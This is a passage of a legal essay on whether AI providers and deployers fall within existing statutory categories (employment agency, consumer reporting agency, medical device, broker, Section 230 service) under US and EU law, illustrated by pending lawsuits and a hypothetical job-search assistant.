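A business that uses a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also takes on those duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants probably changes its purpose in this way. A recruiter who pastes a few résumés into a chatbot is harder to classify, because using a system for an unplanned task may not change its intended purpose.

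The original provider must normally cooperate with the new one. But it does not have to if it expressly prohibited anyone from turning its system into a high-risk one, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer responsible for a system it cannot fully document. Other provisions require the makers of general-purpose AI models to give technical information to businesses that build on them, so the employer may still get some of what it needs.

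Under a similar rule in Colorado, the original developer is no longer responsible as a developer if an unaffiliated company modifies the software in a way that changes its intended use. Both laws give providers a good reason to describe their products' purposes narrowly. This protection is fair when a customer misuses a product, but less so when the provider knows that many customers ignore its terms.

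### Software as a product in Europe

People who want compensation in the EU have to use other laws. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if no one proves the manufacturer was at fault. It expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to bring their laws into line.

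A European court would therefore not have to decide whether an app like Character.AI is a product or a service, as Judge Conway did in Florida. But the directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so the dispute in *Garcia* over whether a claim concerns the app's design or its words could still arise.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company whose technology is hard to inspect. A court can order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer, much as a deployer can become a provider under the AI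 Act.

Its main limit is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of personal data files. A patient injured by faulty software could claim compensation, but a rejected job applicant or a business defamed by a chatbot could not.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped some of these people. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had failed in its duties, a court could have presumed that this failure caused the AI's harmful output. One of the Commission's examples was a job applicant who suffers discrimination in a hiring process that uses AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

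The withdrawal probably hurts rejected job applicants less than it hurts other claimants. EU discrimination law already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant establishes facts that suggest it. That rule does not help a business defamed by a chatbot, because defamation claims depend on national law.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer could face the same liability if it substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it. The bill would settle whether an AI system is a product in a case like *Garcia*, but it would not resolve the free-speech objection. Congress has not passed the bill,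 which will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

Other federal proposals would restrict what states can do. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Trump administration has since tried other ways to limit state AI laws. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports on a proposed FTC policy statement warning companies that they risk deceiving consumers, which federal law prohibits, if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with state laws.

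Colorado's law is at the centre of this dispute, but *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that the state had already repealed the version federal officials objected to. The FTC's argument is much harder to make against the replacement, which requires companies to tell applicants about the model. That duty does not lead a company to change its model's outputs, whereas a duty to prevent discrimination might. A policy statement also cannot override a state statute by itself, though the threat of federal enforcement might discourage companies from complying with the state law.

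Congress could override these state AI laws. If it did so without replacing them, applicants in Colorado would lose their right to an explanation. They could probably still sue for discrimination under general state law, but they would again have to argue about whether a software vendor is an employment agency or an employer's agent.

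## What the cases share, and whether the gaps are systematic

Where no newer law names AI providers and deployers, a provider's duties can depend on a word or two that legislators chose decades ago. The table compares five definitions. Every court ruling in it came at an early stage of the case, when the judge assumed that the complaint's allegations were true.

| Status | Decisive words | What the AI provider does | Outcome so far | Who remains answerable |
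|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment agency | "procure" employees or jobs | Workday's software allegedly screens people who have already applied | Claim dismissed, but a claim that Workday is the employers' agent continues | Employers, and Workday if the plaintiffs prove agency |
| Consumer reporting agency | "assembling or evaluating" information | Eightfold's software scores applicants, allegedly using outside data | No reported ruling on the motion to dismiss | Employers for discrimination; perhaps nobody for the reporting duties if Eightfold wins |
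| Medical device maker | "intended" to diagnose or treat | General chatbots answer medical questions without claiming a medical purpose | No court ruling; the FDA does not regulate them as devices | Developers, under general law |
| Broker | "effecting transactions" for others | An AI agent chooses shares and sends the order to a registered broker | No ruling on the agents' developers | The broker for carrying out the trade; nobody clearly for its suitability |
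| Online service with Section 230 immunity | information from "another" provider | Meta's software allegedly wrote parts of scam advertisements | Judge refused immunity, then dismissed the class action under securities law | The scammers, and possibly Meta in other kinds of lawsuit |

Only the employment agency claim has failed because of the definition, and it failed twice. Judge Lin had already found in January 2024 that Mobley's first complaint did not show Workday "procuring" employees, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024). The case continued because the same laws also cover "any agent", which may include Workday. Meta lost its argument over immunity, and the other three questions are open. Perplexity won its appeal against Amazon, but that dispute was about the word "access" in an anti-hacking law, not a duty that intermediaries owe.

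There is therefore little evidence yet that AI providers generally escape these definitions, but better evidence that the definitions fit them awkwardly. Lawyers and scholars offer several explanations for the awkward fit.

### Software that does part of a job

Early debates about AI and law concentrated on what the law should do when an AI system replaces a human actor, which Kaminski calls the "substitution effect" in *The Developing Law of AI*. Software often takes over only one part of a job, though this framing suggests that it takes over the whole. A headhunter finds candidates, assesses them and recommends some, so legislators could cover the whole service with the word "procure". Workday's software allegedly only assesses and rejects candidates, and the employment agency claim failed for that reason.

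Trading agents divide the work in another way. A traditional stockbroker recommended a share and then bought it. On Robinhood, a customer's AI agent can choose the share while Robinhood carries out the order. The duty to check suitability depends on the recommendation. *AI Agents are not ready* describes a similar problem in agency law, which treats each relationship as a pair of principal and agent even though trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape how an AI agent behaves.

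*Kistler* doesn't fit this explanation. JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* notes that the complaint describes Eightfold's tools as assembling and evaluating "information on prospective employees", and the FCRA requires only one of those activities. If the allegations are true, Eightfold gathers the information, evaluates it and delivers the result, which is the whole job of a background-check firm.

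The problem also arises without AI, because any business that does one step of a regulated job can escape a definition that covers only a different step. In the 2015 LinkedIn case, the court dismissed the complaint partly on the ground that employers used Reference Searches to find people who might know a candidate, not to decide whom to hire. Mintz reports that this extra step was enough to protect LinkedIn.

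### Calling the product a tool

Providers regularly describe themselves as software companies. In a July 2026 brief, Eightfold told the court that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, and that the FCRA is a lasting solution, "just to a different problem" (MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026)).

The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's assistant as "a tool, not a person" suggests that calling an AI product a tool can work as a defense. But the court reached that conclusion after examining which computers contacted Amazon's, so it didn't rely on the label alone. Workday called itself a software vendor, but Judge Lin quoted its own advertising against it. Meta's claim that its advertising tools were neutral also failed to defeat the *Bouck* complaint under Section 230.

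The outcome of Eightfold's case may likewise depend on what the company did. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* quotes Eightfold's statement that it does "not scrape social media and the like", which contradicts a central allegation. If the evidence supports that statement, Eightfold will have a good defence whatever it calls its product.

A company's description of its product matters much more in device law, where such claims are part of the legal test. A disclaimer can therefore help a chatbot company avoid FDA regulation, while a similar clause in Workday's contracts would probably do little in a discrimination case.

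### Facts that only the provider has

*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's independence "veils" the human choices behind it. Because the system can't bear responsibility itself, the paper predicts that new responsibility gaps will appear and existing ones will widen.

The *Suddeth* plaintiffs, who said only Meta had the full facts, initially lost. The *Bouck* investors got past the Section 230 defence, and they could cite a journalist's test of Meta's tool. A plaintiff whose case depends on what software did may need someone to have tested it before the lawsuit begins.

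But Perplexity won because the Ninth Circuit had a detailed account of how its assistant worked, so secrecy does not explain that victory. Mobley's employment agency claim would have failed even with complete openness, because a judge who had read every line of Workday's code would still have had to decide what "procure" means.

Secrecy mainly makes proof difficult, and a broader definition would not change that. Record-keeping rules might help more. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill, would require consumer-facing agents to keep records of their actions and act only within limits that the user has authorized and can revoke, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

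### Systems with no single purpose

Device law supports this explanation well, because a general chatbot can answer a question about pneumonia without its developer having declared any medical purpose. *Mind The Gap* (2026) makes a broader version of the argument about the EU's AI Act, which relies on a system's "intended purpose". An AI agent works out new ways to reach its goal as it runs, so a purpose fixed in advance may reveal little about what it will do. *Mind The Gap* also argues that the Act's separation of providers from deployers breaks down when an agent combines several companies' components.

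The second criticism goes too far, because the Act has rules for deployers who change a system's purpose and for suppliers of general-purpose models. Its drafters therefore foresaw that the roles would shift. They may not have foreseen how often this would happen, or that an agent could move into a high-risk use without anyone at the deployer deciding that it should.

Other European laws raise similar doubts. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) observes that when an agent processes personal data for a user, it is unclear whether the data controller is the user, the agent's provider or the publisher of the content. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, lists the "core platform services" it covers. A white paper from ICLE, a US law and economics centre, suggests that AI agents could become new gateways to goods and information without fitting any category on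 that list.

The hiring cases count against this explanation, because Workday and Eightfold both sell these features for an obvious purpose and still dispute their legal status. A general purpose also does not always keep a company out of a legal category, since a chatbot developer might count as an investment adviser simply because its users often ask about shares.

Where generality does protect a company, it creates a bad incentive. Human agents must use whatever special skills they have. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt considers applying the same rule to AI, which would hold an agent built for one field to a higher standard than a general one doing the same task. Kolt warns that large developers might then avoid specialized agents and leave them to companies with fewer resources, whose products could be less safe. Device law already creates a similar incentive.

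### Discretion as a dividing line

Several of these disputes seem to depend on whether software or a person made the choice. Judge Lin distinguished Workday's scoring from a spreadsheet that applies the employer's own rule. The SEC staff's conditions for crypto interfaces rule out most discretion over trades. Under Section 230, a platform that arranges an advertiser's words is safer from liability than one that adds its own. A developer could use Chang's scale of decisional weight to get a fair idea of which features create legal risk in those fields.

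Consumer reporting law doesn't follow the pattern. A firm that copies court records into a background report may exercise no judgment, but it is still "assembling" information. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* adds that the FCRA's duties can apply whether a recruiter, a fixed rule or a machine-learning model makes the decision. Chang in effect concedes, when explaining why the *Kistler* plaintiffs chose the FCRA, that the scale does not determine whom that Act covers.

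Whether something counts as a medical device doesn't consistently depend on discretion either. A thermometer is a device even though it has no discretion, while a chatbot that assesses a person's symptoms may not be one. Discretion matters to the exclusion for decision support software, which depends partly on whether a doctor can review the advice. But software that analyzes X-rays remains a device even if a doctor carefully checks its results.

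Even where discretion matters, some of it is unavoidable. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent has to decide which site to use, what to sell, whom to sell it to and how to advertise. A much more detailed instruction would still need interpreting, as the *Restatement of Agency* recognizes for human agents. Courts would therefore have to ask how much discretion the software has, and over what.

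They would also have to decide what follows from the answer. Kolt quotes a warning that if liability for an agent's wrongs depends on control, companies could avoid liability by failing to control their AI. Kolt would instead base liability on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. In hiring, that would usually make the vendor responsible for a biased model and the employer responsible for recruiters who accept its scores without thinking. Kolt's approach seems a better guide than control, but it is a proposal for new rules and doesn't help a judge interpret "procure".

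### Why general law may be enough

Someone who can't use a specialized statute can still rely on other laws. Maarten Herbosch, whose work The Regulatory Review summarizes, thinks tort law needs only targeted refinements for AI agents. Courts could treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, and they already handle similar problems of causation in medical malpractice cases. Bans on deceptive business practices apply to most companies, whether or not they count as brokers or agencies. Mills reports that attorneys general from 14 states declared in September 2026 that they could still enforce disparate-impact rules under state law.

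*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) offers the most useful general principle: nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. It proposes holding people and companies responsible for what AI does on their behalf, for carelessly designing, training or supervising it, and for offering others a program that creates foreseeable risks.

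Their approach also deals with missing intent by having courts presume that an AI program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. If a trading agent placed and cancelled orders in a way that foreseeably misled the market, the case could proceed even if no human had planned to deceive. This would change the law substantially, particularly criminal law, where a judge could not simply substitute the presumption for the intent a statute requires.

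For defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare a language model to a defectively designed product instead of a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training material with care, filter and test the output, and fix problems as they emerged. Warning users would not excuse a careless design. That rule would have given Walters a better answer to OpenAI's disclaimers, though he would still have had no losses to recover. The law protects speakers who make honest mistakes for fear of silencing people, and Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to software. Courts may hesitate to agree, because a company that fears lawsuits can make its chatbot refuse to discuss public figures, and readers would lose true information along with the false.

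None of this requires treating software as a legal person. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate a system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct and from governance, such as regulation and insurance. Their framework covers several fields of law and compares the US with the EU. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they would reserve legal personhood for humans and the entities the law already designates, because attribution "can operate without status". A court could hold a developer, deployer or user responsible for an AI system's conduct without first deciding the system's legal status.

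Human intermediaries have also fallen outside legal definitions. Santander won in *Henson* with no AI involved, Lowe could keep publishing his newsletters after losing his registration, and Airbnb did not need an estate agent's licence. Legislators may have good reasons to leave some businesses out. A judge who read "evaluate" broadly enough to cover every program that sorts applications could impose disclosure and dispute procedures on makers of ordinary office software.

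Chang answers a similar objection about agent liability by noting that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced such liability for decades without collapsing. The three cases cited for this involved a pension provider, a public personnel board and a health plan, so they show little about recruiters. Chang's other reply, that vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract, is more convincing for Workday, which has more than 10,000 business customers, than for a small developer. Colorado's new law will also void some of those contract clauses.

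Some scholars look outside the law. Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl (2026) argue that modern software engineering already addresses several fears about AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. For example, a company that runs an agent through its own servers can block a dangerous action for every user at once. Such controls work well when an agent malfunctions, but poorly when it does what its developer wants, as when a shopping assistant favours sites that pay commission.

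Lee (2025) addresses that second problem in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*. The "shadow principals" are developers who keep a hidden influence over agents that supposedly act for their users. Lee thinks agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with them, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

### Comparing software with a person in the same role

General law is best at compensating people after an injury. Many status-based duties are meant to apply before an injury, or without one. For example, an employer must show applicants a consumer report before rejecting them, and an investment adviser must disclose conflicts of interest. Negligence law has no close equivalent to these duties.

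A missing duty is an accountability gap only if a human intermediary would have owed it. Neither Mobley's failed employment agency claim nor the dismissal of *Bouck* shows such a gap, because the result would probably have been the same if people had done the software's work.

Whether *Kistler* shows a gap depends on what Eightfold does. A firm whose staff researched applicants and sold ratings to employers would normally be a consumer reporting agency. If Eightfold does the same work but falls outside that category because it uses software, that is a gap. If it only helps employers sort information they already hold, there may be no gap.

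Medical and investment advice are clearer examples. People who give such advice for a living usually need a licence or registration. AI developers offer something similar at a much larger scale, mostly without a licence or registration, though the SEC could still decide that some of them are investment advisers. In both fields, the software gives people personal advice that they may be unable to check.

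Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* helps explain why this kind of work is different. Marks argues that the older proposal to make online platforms owe loyalty to their users failed because platforms lacked a defined purpose, real delegation from users and vulnerability based on trust. Companies now encourage all three by marketing AI as an adviser, therapist or agent. Ayres and Balkin would require the highest standard of care from a company that uses AI for such work. But someone must still decide when a general assistant has started doing it, which is another question of definition.

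So the gaps look systematic in professional advice but not across all the fields in the table. More gaps could appear as AI agents begin dealing mainly with one another. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that enforcement matters more than legal status. Corporations act through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace, and so do the Hindu idols and rivers that some legal systems treat as persons. But an AI agent may have no identifiable human behind it.

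*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise calls for a way to establish, for each act of an agent, whom it acted for, whether that person had legal capacity, whether the agent had authority, and what rights and obligations resulted. It argues that existing legal processes are too slow to provide these answers. That problem has not yet arisen in the main lawsuits, where the plaintiffs knew which company to sue.

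### One assistant in several roles

Suppose Ana, a 52-year-old warehouse worker with a bad back, pays $15 a month for an AI job-search assistant that looks for vacancies and applies on her behalf. It also sells employers a profile of her that includes a rating of her reliability. Ana sometimes asks it about her back.

The company fits the definition of an employment agency much better than Workday does, because it procures job opportunities for Ana. It probably also procures employees for employers, which matters if she wants to sue for age discrimination. If it failed to put her forward because of her age or a disability, she could sue the company directly, though she might have to prove intent.

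The profiles could make the company a consumer reporting agency, because it evaluates Ana and sells the result to employers for use in hiring. The company might argue that she asked it to send the profile, much as she would send a résumé, but the employers' payments weaken that argument. If the rating used only her dealings with the assistant, such as how quickly she answered messages, the company could try to claim the exclusion for "transactions or experiences". If the assistant interviewed her former manager, the company might use the exclusion for recruiters, provided it had her consent. It would qualify for that exclusion only because it finds people jobs, so its status as a recruiter could reduce its duties as a consumer reporting agency.

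The assistant's advice about Ana's back probably would not make it a medical device, because the company sells it for job hunting. Advertising it as a way to treat back pain could change that. The exclusion for decision support software would not apply, since Ana is not a health professional. If she was injured after following careless advice to keep lifting, she would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

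The roles become harder to separate if the assistant lowers Ana's reliability rating because she mentioned her back. A consumer reporting agency may not include medical information in a report for employers unless the information is relevant and the person has given specific written consent. The company could argue that the profile contains a number, not medical information, and Ana could answer that the number is partly based on what she said about her health. She might also have a disability discrimination claim, but she would first have to find out why the rating fell.

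The company is not a broker as long as the assistant places no trades. If the assistant told Ana to sell her shares in her old employer, that would be investment advice. One such answer would probably not make the company an investment adviser, but regularly giving paying users that kind of advice might.

Section 230 would probably protect the company if it forwarded a former manager's false reference unchanged, but probably not if the assistant invented a dismissal for theft. Ana could then sue for defamation and point to the job she lost, but she would have to show that the company had been careless.

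Ana might also object that employers pay the company to rate her. A human agent would need her informed consent to take that money. Under agency law, the company would need her consent only if a court found that it was her legal agent, which the company would almost certainly deny in its terms of service.
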